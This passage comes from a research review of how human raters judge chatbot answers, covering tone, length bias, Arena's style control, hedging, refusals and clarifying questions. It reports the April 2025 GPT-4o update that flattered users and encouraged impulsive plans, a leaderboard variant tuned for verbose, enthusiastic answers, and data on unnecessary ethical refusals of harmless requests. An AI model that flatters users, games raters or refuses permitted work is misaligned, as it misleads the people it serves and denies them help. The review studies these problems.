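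These win rates are not adjusted for which model wrote the answer. LMArena began the analysis because recent models seemed more expressive than older ones. If recent models are also better, a cheerful answer will often win on merit. LMArena therefore fitted a regression that estimates the effects of tone, length, formatting and emoji alongside each model's overall strength. A very positive tone had a coefficient of 0.029 and a neutral tone −0.026, compared with 0.238 for length. If these are log-odds for a complete change of tone, a very positive answer would beat a neutral one from an equally strong model only about 51% of the time. The exact figure depends on how the regression scales each feature, but tone matters far less than the raw win rates suggest.

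The effect was still large enough to change the leaderboard. After the adjustment, Grok 3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the rankings, and the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose. The coefficient for emoji was only −0.004, so there is no sign that voters reward them once the tone is the same.

Adjusting for a model's average strength doesn't account for the quality of a particular answer, so some of the penalty on negative tone may be a penalty on being wrong, or on telling users that they are wrong. LMArena's sample "negative" answer is a slightly irritable reply to a puzzle about how many sisters Sally has. It says seven, but the correct answer is one, so a voter who rejected it could have been reacting to the error. The sample "very negative" answer correctly but bluntly tells a user that nobody ever moved Egypt across the Golden Gate Bridge and that the question is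 nonsense. A label for tone can therefore also pick up disagreement with the user.

### A human-like manner

Developers often assume that people want a chatbot to sound like a person. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HUMT DUMT*, found a slight preference for the opposite. They measured human-like tone with GPT-2, an old and fairly small language model. For a text s, the score is

T(s) = log [ P("He said s" or "She said s") / P("It said s") ]

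A text scores high if GPT-2 assigns it a higher probability after "he said" or "she said" than after "it said". The score is positive for "Hello!" and negative for a block of code. It is based on only the first 300 characters of an answer. The scores broadly matched the judgements of four human annotators.

In all five preference datasets the researchers examined, the preferred answers were less human-like on average. The difference was largest in PRISM, at 4%, and was 1% or 2% in HH-RLHF, Arena and the other two. These percentages are differences in the ratio inside the logarithm, not in how often people chose an answer. Within PRISM, the pattern held for conversations about religion, elections, relationships, careers and popular culture. Greetings were the exception, with preferred answers 3% more human-like, but that difference was not statistically significant. PRISM participants' age,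 gender, race and experience did not explain their preferences.

It is doubtful that people objected to the human-like manner itself, because in two of the paper's examples the rejected answers sound human but are also less useful. In one, a programmer asks how to make some code asynchronous. The rejected answer says only "No problem, I can help you with that!", while the preferred one starts listing methods. In the other, the rejected answer asks for more context instead of attempting the task. The comparison does not adjust for these differences in usefulness.

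Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky also trained a version of Llama 3 8B to sound less human, using 500 preference pairs in which the preferred answer had the lower score. For each of 500 prompts, three people then compared its answer with the original model's. The less human-like model won on 40% of prompts and the original on 36%, a difference that chance could easily produce. The training may also have taught the model other things that people like, since people had actually preferred the chosen answer in every training pair. A model trained on ordinary preference pairs would have been a fairer comparison, but the researchers compared theirs with one only on automatic tests.

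The participants' comments suggest that tastes differ. Some liked the original model for being "friendly" and "engaging". Others found it too friendly, or preferred the new model because it was less wordy. One disliked "the AI implying that it's sorry since they do not feel things".

This can be consistent with the Arena result, even though human-like answers tend to be warmer on the same measure, with a correlation of 0.45. Both effects are small, and a correlation of that size still allows many answers to have one quality without the other. Raters could easily favour "Great news, a one-line change fixes this!", which is cheerful but doesn't suggest that the writer has a life of its own, and reject "I'm not sure I follow", which sounds human but isn't cheerful.

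### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of ratings going wrong involved ordinary users of ChatGPT, which 500 million people used every week at the time. OpenAI has described the case in two accounts. On 24 April 2025 the company began releasing an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model. The updated model flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI responded on Sunday 27 April by changing the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

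The first account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blames too much attention to "short-term feedback" and too little to how people's interactions with the chatbot change over time. A fuller account published on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says that OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, changed how the model used memory and brought in fresher data. OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial alone, but believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

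Adding a reward signal from users can favor flattery even if the main signal is unchanged. Suppose the total reward is a weighted sum, and a flattering answer scores 0.3 lower than a frank one on the main signal but 0.2 higher on the users' signal. The flattering answer gets the higher total reward when the users' signal has more than 1.5 times the weight of the main one. These numbers are only an illustration, since OpenAI has not published the weights it gives its reward signals.

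The update generally scored well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Such trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people use the model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but its pre-release checks did not include a test for it. The company released the update based on the evaluation and trial results despite the testers' concerns, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

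Afterwards the company said that it would:

- add tests for sycophancy to its release process;
- treat problems of behaviour, including personality, deception and hallucination, as reasons to block a release, even when user trials look good;
- give more weight to hands-on testing, and let some users try new models early if they wished;
- revise its use of feedback so that long-term satisfaction counts for more.

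The case shows that favourable user ratings can accompany behaviour that the developer considers harmful a few days later. The ratings also came from the people being flattered, unlike those from the crowdworkers who judged the misconceptions in Sharma and colleagues' study. This makes the case more relevant to praise than most published datasets.

But it doesn't show how much users liked the flattery. They were rating a whole model, which also had fresher data and other changes, and OpenAI hasn't published a comparison with and without the thumbs signal. The company wrote only that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". It also said that memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues found separate support for that. When they put a short profile of the user in front of a message, 14 models became more likely to agree when they should not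 have, by 7 percentage points on average, without further training.

The case also doesn't set human judgement against some better standard. OpenAI doesn't say where the main reward signal came from. If it came from a reward model trained on careful comparisons by paid raters, then human preferences were restraining the flattery as well as encouraging it, and the company's mistake was giving too much weight to quick reactions. It is also unclear how typical the episode is. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three families of open models at each stage of training and found that the preference stage made them more sycophantic in only four of nine comparisons.

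## Are short answers marked down for being short?

The annotator in Lambert's example picked the longer answer about Paris, and raters do the same slightly more often than not. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, found that the chosen answer was the longer one in around 60% of pairs in a mix of about 700,000 preference pairs that developers have used to train several strong open reward models. But GPT-4 supplied the labels for UltraFeedback, the largest source in the mix, so this figure is a poor measure of human taste. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, report a share of 58% in part of HH-RLHF, where people made the choices.

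*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites two more figures, 57.1% for Chatbot Arena and 57.7% for PRISM. These are the rates at which people's choices matched a rule to select the answer that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity". Both figures come from *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024), which used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, rather than a word count to judge length. The researchers had the model suggest rules that might explain raters' choices, kept the rules that looked like biases, and had the model apply each one to about 13,000 pairs.

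Despite its wording, the rule probably comes closer to testing whether raters prefer the longer answer than whether they enjoy bloated ones. GPT-4o-mini labelled it as applicable to 97% of pairs in both datasets, yet most answers in PRISM can hardly have been bloated, since the models had instructions to stay within 50 words.

| Data | Who chose | Longer answer chosen | Gap on the Bradley–Terry scale |
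|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-model training mix | People and AI models | about 60% | 0.41 |
| HH-RLHF (part) | Crowdworkers | 58% | 0.32 |
| PRISM | Survey participants | 57.7% | 0.31 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to the site | 57.1% | 0.29 |
| AlpacaEval | Four annotators per pair | 52.2% | 0.09 |

The last three rows rely on GPT-4o-mini's judgments of which answer was too long. The AlpacaEval benchmark has human labels for 648 pairs, too few to distinguish 52.2% from an even split.

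These shares don't account for quality, and longer answers differ from shorter ones in other ways that raters like. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to compare the answers in 10,000 Arena pairs from summer 2024 on a list of traits. A trait's "strength" is roughly the share of pairs in which voters chose the answer with more of the trait, minus the share in which they chose the other. Strength was 16 points for being more verbose, 11 for being more factually correct and 10 for giving more examples. An answer with more examples is nearly always longer, so these numbers overlap.

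### Content or a sign of effort?

Suppose someone asks how to get red wine out of a carpet. One chatbot replies "use salt", and another explains how much salt to use, how long to leave it and what to do if the stain has dried. Raters who choose the longer reply are not making a mistake, because it is more useful. But if a reply takes four paragraphs to say only "use salt", raters who care only about content should like it no better than the two-word version. Those who treat length as a sign of effort or knowledge may prefer it, especially if they are skimming.

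Some evidence favours the content explanation. Findeis and colleagues found that when one answer in a pair was "overly general and vague", people chose it only 27% of the time in Arena and 26% in PRISM, so the preference for longer answers doesn't extend to vague ones. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of answers in several languages, found that people slightly preferred the longer answer. This preference grew with the difference in length, but weakened once the difference passed 100 words. The paper suggests that the longest answers may have contained gibberish because the models were not very good at some of the languages, which would mean that the raters read closely enough to notice it.

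In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) make the fullest case that judges prefer longer answers for their content. They divide an answer's quality into "desirability" (qualities such as correctness and consistency) and "information mass" (the amount of information it contains). They then altered GPT-4's answers and had GPT-4 compare them with the originals. Answers pasted three times, which were longer but contained no new information, lost more often than they won. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones.

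The pasting result shows that length alone doesn't guarantee a win, but the test is easy, since even a careless reader may notice the same text three times. The comparison of detailed and concise answers is harder to interpret. Hu and colleagues measure information by conditional entropy, which is how unpredictable the answer is given the prompt. Almost any new sentence adds some entropy, whether or not the reader needs the sentence, so the measure rises with length and can't separate the two explanations. The comparison also used a language model as the judge. In one of the paper's examples, about whether a tweet is offensive, GPT-4 votes for the verbose answer, while people vote for the concise one.

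Psychologists have studied the effort explanation in other settings. In a 1984 experiment by Petty and Cacioppo, students read either three or nine arguments for a new university exam, all strong or all weak. Students who thought the exam would never affect them found nine arguments more convincing than three, even when the arguments were weak. Students who expected to sit the exam found nine more convincing only when the arguments were strong. Petty and Cacioppo concluded that people judge a case by the number of arguments when they have little reason to think about the arguments themselves.

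Perceived effort can also sway people directly. *The Effort Heuristic* (Kruger et al., 2004) found that people thought more highly of a poem if they believed the poet had spent 18 hours on it instead of four. Length is a reasonable sign of effort in human writing, since longer pieces usually take longer to write, but a bad one for chatbots, which can produce five paragraphs in seconds.

Many paid raters did not ask the questions and will not use the answers they compare. If they rely on length as a shortcut for judging quality, people who know the subject should rely on it less. *Feedback Forensics* gives some support for this from MultiPref, a dataset in which two experts and two non-experts judged each pair of answers. The strength of verbosity was 30 to 32 points for experts and 37 for non-experts.

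That difference is small, and the experts still favoured verbose answers about twice as strongly as Arena's voters. The experts' choices also followed formatting and formal language less closely, so the experts may just have used a wider range of criteria. Research on essay marking gives another reason for caution. Fleckenstein and colleagues (2020) found that highly trained professional markers gave longer essays better marks than the writers' language proficiency could explain, while trainee teachers gave length less weight. The professionals may have been biased, or they may have known that able students write more.

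### An experiment with lawyers

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, come closer to testing the effect of length. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write drafts for 30 legal tasks, such as summarising a statute or revising a contract clause, using prompts designed to produce three levels of quality. Practising lawyers preferred the draft intended to be better 67% of the time. But that draft was also longer in 99% of comparisons, so the lawyers might have been choosing by length.

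The researchers therefore brought back 12 of the lawyers to review pairs they had already judged. The excellent draft stayed the same, but Claude rewrote the weaker one to be longer than the excellent draft by about as many words as it had previously been shorter. For example, if the excellent draft had 2,000 words and the weaker one 1,000, the new version had about 3,000. Over 300 judgements, the share preferring the excellent draft fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

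If reversing the lengths changed nothing else, these two numbers are enough to separate length from quality. Let Q be the advantage from quality and L the advantage from length:

before: 50% + Q + L = 70.3%
after: 50% + Q − L = 43.7%

Solving the equations gives L = 13.3 percentage points for length and Q = 7.0 for quality, so about two-thirds of the excellent drafts' original lead is associated with their length. The same calculation on the Bradley–Terry scale gives about 0.56 for length and 0.30 for quality. With only 12 lawyers, the estimate is rough, and the 95% confidence interval for L is 5.7 to 20.5 points.

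The assumption that nothing else changed is doubtful, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. A draft three times as long as its predecessor may contain new analysis, in which case the calculation counts some of the improvement in quality as an effect of length. If the extra words were mostly padding, the calculation understates the effect of length. The lawyers had also read the excellent draft once before, and no comparison group judged the original pairs twice.

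In the original comparisons, the lawyers chose the longer, better draft 64% of the time when the difference in length was smallest and 66% when it was largest. If they were rewarding extra content, 1,000 extra words should have counted for more than 100. The small change fits the idea that they used length as a shortcut. They may have noticed which draft was longer but given little weight to how much longer it was.

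### Arena's style control

Arena had a reason to separate length from quality, because its votes determine a public ranking. In August 2024, many users were surprised that GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude models so low. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang tested whether the style of the answers could explain these rankings.

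Arena's ordinary scores are Bradley–Terry strengths, which a regression fits to all the votes. Li and colleagues added four measures of style to the regression: the answer's length in tokens, and its numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. For each measure they took the difference between the two answers and divided it by their sum. For length this is

z = (tokens in A − tokens in B) / (tokens in A + tokens in B)

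Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative. Twenty extra tokens give a z of 0.33 if the answers have 40 and 20 tokens, but only 0.02 if they have 520 and 500. After a further step that puts the four measures on a comparable scale, the regression becomes

log-odds of A beating B = (strength of A − strength of B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

The regression estimates the models' strengths and the four style coefficients γ together. It can separate them because the same model writes the longer answer in some contests and the shorter one in others. If models win more often when their answers are longer, the length coefficient goes up and the strengths of habitually wordy models go down. Suppose A beats B 57% of the time, a lead of 0.28, and the regression attributes 0.20 of that lead to length. A's adjusted lead is then 0.08, so A would win about 52% of contests between answers of equal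 length.

Length had by far the largest coefficient, and Li and colleagues call the effects of formatting "second order". In *Feedback Forensics*, structured formatting scored slightly higher on strength than verbosity in Arena votes, but that comparison did not control for length. Much of the apparent preference for lists and headings may come from the length of the answers that contain them.

The length coefficient of 0.238 in LMArena's analysis of tone came from the same kind of regression. If one unit is a standard deviation of the relative difference in length, an answer longer by that much wins 56% of otherwise even contests, an advantage of about 41 Elo points. Differences in length are often smaller than that, so on average the longer answer would win about 55% of otherwise even contests, only a little below the raw 57%. Most of the preference for longer answers on Arena therefore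 doesn't seem to come from better models writing more.

After the adjustment, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first with the latest ChatGPT model, and Llama 3.1 405B moved up to third.

But, as with tone, the adjustment doesn't account for the quality of each answer. Li and colleagues give the example of a reasoning problem, where working through the steps makes an answer both longer and more likely to be right. The regression would attribute some of that success to length, and so penalise a model for being thorough. Li and colleagues planned randomised trials to address this.

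Length can also be correlated with features that the regression leaves out. Lamparth and colleagues studied eight models' replies to people whose behaviour Reddit users had condemned. Replies that endorsed the behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than those that did not, after adjustment for the model and the post. Disagreeing politely takes more words, so voters who dislike disagreement may favour shorter answers in such cases, which would partly hide a preference for length.

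Arena made the style-controlled ranking its default for text in 2025 and kept the uncontrolled version as an option. The votes still reflect what people like. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese weekly report on the rankings, said in September 2026 that the scores show users' subjective preferences and are not a test of absolute ability. The ten highest-ranked models that week were within about 15 points of each other. A model can gain 15 points with answers less than a standard deviation longer than its rivals', so the order at the top can depend on how well the adjustment works.

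### Llama 4 Maverick

On 5 April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model with downloadable weights, and advertised an Arena score of 1417, which put it in second place. The score came from a different version, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental. Meta noted in its announcement that the tested version was optimised for conversation, but many people missed this. Users soon noticed that the version on Arena wrote long, excited answers full of emoji, while the one they had downloaded did not. When Arena added the released version to the ranking a few days later, it came 32nd.

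Meta said that it experiments with many custom variants, and that the experimental model was a version tuned for chat that also did well on Arena. Arena replied that Meta's interpretation of its policy did not match what it expected from developers, and that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised to suit human preferences. Arena also published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's contests so that people could judge the answers, and said it would update its policies.

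Findeis and colleagues used these published answers to compare the two versions after Meta's experimental model was no longer available. They gave the released model the same prompts and had Gemini compare each pair of answers. The experimental version was more verbose in nearly every pair, with a strength of 97 points. It also used more bold and italic text (96 points), sounded more enthusiastic (95) and engaged more actively with the user (95).

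The case shows that a developer can tune a model's manner to suit Arena's voters. It does not show how much of the difference in rank came from length, because the two versions differed in many features at once. Findeis and colleagues did not test which version gave better answers. The experimental version dropped after LMArena adjusted for tone, which suggests that enthusiasm contributed to the difference.

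Private testing gives developers another way to find out what voters like. *The Leaderboard Illusion* counted 27 private variants that Meta tested on Arena before releasing Llama 4, and argued that picking the best of many variants inflates scores. Arena replied that the inflation is small, around 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and disappears as new votes come in. New votes should correct the score of a variant that was merely lucky. But if a variant won because voters liked its long, enthusiastic answers, new voters will probably like them too. Arena also argued that any larger gain must come from "substantial model improvements", but a variant can gain votes by writing longer answers that are no more useful.

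## How do raters treat answers that hold back?

A chatbot can hold back by hedging, admitting ignorance, asking what the user meant or refusing. Such answers tend to be short, so raters who prefer longer answers mark them down, but a penalty remains in studies that adjust for length. It is usually smaller for hedges than for refusals, and some instructions lead raters to reward holding back instead. The penalty isn't always a bias, since someone who asks for a recipe has good reason to prefer an answer that gives one over "I'm not sure."

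### Hedges

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) looked for hedges such as "I'm not sure" in four datasets that developers had used to train an open reward model. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones, so raters chose about 47% of the texts with a hedge. Raters also showed no preference for added confidence. Phrases such as "I'm 100% certain" appeared in 2.95% of rejected texts and 2.72% of chosen ones, so raters chose 48% of the texts with such a phrase.

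In direct comparisons, raters chose plain text about 9% more often than either hedged or emphatic text, and emphatic text about 8% more often than hedged text. Zhou and colleagues conclude that raters are biased against uncertainty but not in favour of certainty. The three figures don't fit together well, because if plain text leads both of the others by the same margin, hedged and emphatic text should be about level. Each figure comes from a different set of pairs, and the answers in those sets may have differed in quality.

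When the researchers gave nine chat models four-option multiple-choice questions, 53% of the answers that expressed certainty were correct, compared with 32% of those that hedged. A rater who can't check the facts therefore has some reason to prefer the more confident answer. The counts in the preference data don't adjust for this difference in accuracy. One of the four datasets has "Synthetic" in its name, so some of the choices probably didn't come from people.

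The OpenAssistant reward model, trained on these datasets, penalized hedging much more heavily. Zhou and colleagues used it to score replies to questions about capital cities, built around phrases such as "I think it's". Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, confident ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. On the Bradley–Terry scale, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged replies would mean that raters choose the plain one 99.7% of the time, but the labels show no preference nearly that strong. Because a hedge makes up much of such a short reply, these scores are a poor guide to how the model would score a long answer containing one "probably".

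People seem to use hedges well when they have something at stake, which makes the penalty on hedging matter more. In a game that Zhou and colleagues devised, an AI agent called Marvin answered questions about the capitals of little-known countries. Players won a point for relying on a correct answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and scored nothing if they chose to look it up. When Marvin hedged only its wrong answers, players made the right decision 97% of the time.

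In another version, Marvin gave five wrong answers confidently during the first 20 of 50 rounds. Players were right 76% of the time in the unreliable rounds and only 86% in the others. When Marvin instead hedged five correct answers, the figures were 66% and 98%, so players recovered from needless hedging but not fully from false confidence. They also relied on plain statements about as often as on confident ones. Each version had only 25 players, and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring fifth. Still, the game penalizes mistakes, whereas a rater who picks a confident wrong answer just moves on to the next pair.

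### Confidence and factual errors

How confident an answer sounds can also affect whether raters notice its mistakes. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. The models had hidden instructions to sound cautious and uncertain, or authoritative and persuasive. Crowdworkers, who were asked to check claims on Wikipedia or Google, then marked factual errors, and the researchers checked a sample of the answers themselves. The table leaves out answers that refused the task.

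| Hidden instruction | Factual errors, according to crowdworkers | Factual errors, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |

The crowdworkers thought the cautious answers contained errors about three times as often as the authoritative ones, but the researchers found errors in them half as often. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong.

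The researchers checked 300 answers across five styles, or around 60 per style. With samples that small, chance could explain the difference they found between cautious and authoritative answers, but it is much less likely to explain why crowdworkers counted so few errors in the authoritative ones. The researchers concede that their own labels are not strictly unbiased, but knowing the hypothesis would have to distort their fact-checking a great deal to turn 2% into 25%.

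A separate group scored the answers for overall quality. Cautious answers got the lowest scores, and across all answers assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68. Much of this penalty may be fair, because the cautious instruction also told the models to write as if they were unfamiliar with the topic. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model replied that it didn't know much about that but could explain how to make regular gin. That reply sounds hesitant, but it also fails to answer the question. The experiment is therefore better evidence that confident wording hides errors from raters than that raters dislike caution in an otherwise equal answer.

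### Refusals

Refusals have a much larger effect. In another experiment, Hosking and colleagues had crowdworkers mark 900 answers for ten kinds of error, while other raters scored the same answers from 1 to 5 by any criteria they liked. Refusals lowered the overall score more than any other error, and much more than factual errors did. The instructions counted a refusal as an error only if the request was reasonable, so the raters who gave these refusals lower scores were mostly right to object. Penalizing them so much more than factual errors is more questionable, since a refusal at least doesn't mislead anyone.

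Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, studied refusals in 49,938 Arena comparisons, each with a single prompt and two answers. Pasch labelled 3,500 answers by hand and used them to build a classifier, which labelled the rest. Its labels matched the hand labels on 88% of the answers left out of its training. The labels separate ethical refusals, which decline a request as harmful or improper, from technical refusals, which decline because of the model's limits, such as having no access to today's gold price. A disclaimer mentions one of these concerns but attempts the task anyway.

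| Type of answer | Won | Lost | Tied | Won against an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36% | 33% | 31% | – |
| Ethical disclaimer | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Technical disclaimer | 30% | 39% | 31% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

Answers with ethical disclaimers do well overall partly because they were often compared with outright refusals. In a regression that adjusts for length, the models involved and how closely each answer follows the wording of the prompt, ethical refusals lowered the chance of winning by 37 percentage points, technical refusals by 21, and disclaimers by 7 to 10. Brevity therefore explains little of the penalty on refusals.

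Pasch suggests that ethical refusals do worst because people find them moralising. Many were also unnecessary. OpenAI's tool for detecting harmful content did not flag 70% of the prompts that led to an ethical refusal, including requests for light-hearted jokes and for ways to cheat in video games. Refusals won 7% of the time on unflagged prompts and 11% on flagged ones, rising to 15% on prompts about illegal activity. Users were somewhat more forgiving when a refusal was better justified, but they still usually voted against it. Users who ask for help with a crime are also unlikely to judge a refusal neutrally.

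In several user studies cited by *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), people preferred refusals that gave an explanation and offered alternatives. In Pasch's data, ethical refusals that were one standard deviation longer won 9 percentage points more often, but extra length made no clear difference to technical refusals. Raters may have liked the explanation or simply the length. Ethical refusals seem to irritate people more than technical ones, but developers still use them. According to *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), which sorted 3,200 replies by how they refuse, most models justify refusing on ethical grounds, which shifts the blame onto the user.

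AI judges favour ethical refusals more than users do. On the same Arena comparisons, ethical refusals won 31% of the time with GPT-4o as the judge, 27% with Llama 3 70B and 8% with users. Part of the gap arises because the AI judges declared far fewer ties. With ties excluded, the figures are 38%, 32% and 14%. The figures for technical refusals are much closer, at 31%, 27% and 26%. A likely reason for the AI judges' preference is that their developers trained them to refuse harmful requests, though they may also be better than users at recognising when a refusal is right. A reward model trained on AI labels can learn to score refusals differently from one trained on users' votes.

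Refusals also have commercial consequences. In *User preferences for large language model refusals*, Kireyev and Vitorino (2025) used Arena data to model how people choose between chatbots when some may refuse. Proprietary models gave better answers but refused more often, which let weaker open models compete for users with risky prompts. A developer that follows these users' preferences therefore has a reason to make its models refuse less, whether or not that is wise.

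### What a dataset can measure

The studies so far began with a feature that the researchers already suspected. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, developed a method that finds features on its own. It separates measurable preferences, the ways in which the two answers in a dataset's pairs tend to differ, from expressed preferences, the differences that predict which answer people chose. The method has three steps:

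1. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The researchers subtract one answer's list from the other's and train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes each difference with a few recurring features. It learns 32 features per dataset, of which about four apply to a typical pair.
2. A language model reads pairs in which a feature is strong and describes what separates the answers, for example "refuses user's request". Another model applies that description to new pairs, and the researchers drop the feature if the results don't match the network's.
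3. A regression estimates how each feature affects the choice when the difference in length is held fixed.

Only the last step uses the raters' choices, in the same kind of regression as Arena's style control. Movva and colleagues convert each feature's coefficient into an average change in win rate. They applied the method to seven datasets after removing questions with objectively correct answers, such as those on mathematics and code. The few features that apply to each pair predicted people's choices with about two-thirds of a reward model's improvement over chance, so they capture much of the information in the labels. The table shows features related to holding back.

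| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Arena | Refuses the request | −31% |
| PRISM | Won't give a personal opinion on a controversial topic | −14% |
| PRISM | Asserts a definite opinion instead of staying neutral | −8% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14% |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | −14% |
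| Reddit | Gives a definite, unqualified answer | +8% |
| Community Alignment | Says the answer depends on the user's preferences and circumstances | +1% |

PRISM's participants disliked both refusals to take a position and firm positions on religion or abortion. They preferred a neutral discussion with some substance. Raters in Community Alignment were nearly indifferent to "it depends" answers. The penalty on hedging therefore varies with the subject and with what the hedge replaces. In HH-RLHF, the feature combines expressing uncertainty with failing to answer, so it can't show how raters would treat a complete answer with stated uncertainty.

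PRISM and Community Alignment show how the answers in a dataset limit which rater preferences it can measure. Both projects asked people to start conversations about values. PRISM drew its answers from 21 models, and those answers often differed in whether they engaged with the question. Community Alignment had one model write four answers expressing different values, so its pairs differ more in content, such as whether they mention the environment. A researcher who looked only at Community Alignment might find no dislike of refusals because its raters had little opportunity to express it.

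### When raters reward evasion

HH-RLHF contains an exception to raters' dislike of refusals. In its harmlessness data, from 2022, crowdworkers marked the more harmful answer, and the other one became the preferred answer for training. Suppose one answer explains how to pick a neighbour's lock and the other says "I can't help with that." The explanation is more harmful, so the refusal becomes the preferred answer, even if it is curt or preachy. An evasive answer to a harmless question could win in the same way.

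These crowdworkers rewarded evasion because Anthropic asked them to judge harm. They might have preferred a thoughtful explanation of why the request was a bad idea, but when people rate harm, such an answer does little or no better than a flat refusal. HH-RLHF also contains the helpfulness data, for which people were not asked to judge harm. This helps explain how the preferences in one dataset can favour both direct answers in general and refusals of violent or illegal requests.

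Arena's voters had the opposite preference. Movva and colleagues found that the refusal feature was strongest in pairs where one answer correctly refused a toxic request and the other often complied. They swapped the chosen and rejected labels on up to 1,000 of these pairs and trained a small reward model on the result. It scored 46.2% on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a test for reward models, compared with 8.9% for the model trained on the original labels. Random guessing would score 25%, so the original model had learned to favour unsafe answers. Swapping the labels did not measurably reduce accuracy on other subjects, such as mathematics and following instructions.

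The corrected model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong. Besides removing noise, swapping labels replaces what voters said they wanted with what the researchers think a model should do. The same change to Arena's leaderboard moved 16 of 30 models by at least 50 Elo points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112.

Other preferences also reverse between datasets. Flippant jokes raised an answer's predicted chance of winning on Reddit and Arena but lowered it in HH-RLHF. Developers often combine datasets for training, and Movva and colleagues warn that conflicting preferences may cancel out or influence the model in unexpected ways. The effect on refusals may depend largely on how many pairs come from each dataset and what kinds of requests they contain.

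### Clarifying questions

If someone asks "Who won the last World Cup?" without naming the sport, the best reply may be a clarifying question. But a rater who compares two opening replies can't see how the conversation would continue after that question. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that raters therefore prefer complete answers based on a guess, and that models trained on the resulting labels learn not to ask.

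When a model asks a clarifying question, one proposal is to let the conversation run for another turn before anyone judges it. Each rater answers the question, reads the model's next reply and decides whether it gave them what they wanted. Suppose that two of five raters meant men's football, and the other three meant women's football, rugby and cricket. A direct answer about men's football satisfies two of them. If asking which sport they meant lets the model answer four of them correctly, the question counts as the better response. A tie goes to the direct answer, so the method doesn't reward needless questions.

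Zhang, Knox and Choi tested this with simulated users, whose intended answers came from existing question-answering datasets. They trained three small models on labels of each kind. Those trained on the longer conversations scored 4–5% higher on F1, a measure of how well answers match the ones users expected. When the models could choose whether to ask a question, the method also made them 3% better at judging when one was necessary.

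These results show that the second turn contains useful information, but not that human raters penalise clarifying questions. The paper presents that claim as speculation. The simulated users also reply patiently every time, while a real person may find the question annoying.

Some direct evidence comes from HH-RLHF, where Movva and colleagues found that giving advice immediately, instead of asking a clarifying question, raised an answer's win rate by 7% at equal length. The crowdworkers were in a live conversation and could have replied to a question, but they had to choose between the answers before seeing what the question would lead to. This fits what Zhang, Knox and Choi suspected, although many of those questions may have been unnecessary.

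### Silence

None of the five datasets described in the first section was designed to show raters empty replies. A blank may occasionally appear when a model fails, but a rater would have no reason to read it as a decision to stay silent. None of Pasch's five categories covers empty replies either.

Under Movva and colleagues' distinction, a preference about silence therefore can't be measured in this data. If neither answer is ever silent, the feature term in the bias equation is always zero, and any value of b fits the labels equally well. A reward model will still score an empty reply, but it has to extrapolate from short answers, refusals and whatever else it has learned.

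The closest evidence on how raters treat silence is their low ratings of bare refusals, but the comparison is weak. A refusal takes a position on the request, which some people find insulting. Silence might seem less judgemental, or it might look like a software fault. It would also sometimes be appropriate, such as when a user writes "don't reply yet, I'm still pasting". To find out what raters think of silence, researchers would have to include an empty reply among the options and tell raters that it was deliberate.

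### Tests that reward guessing

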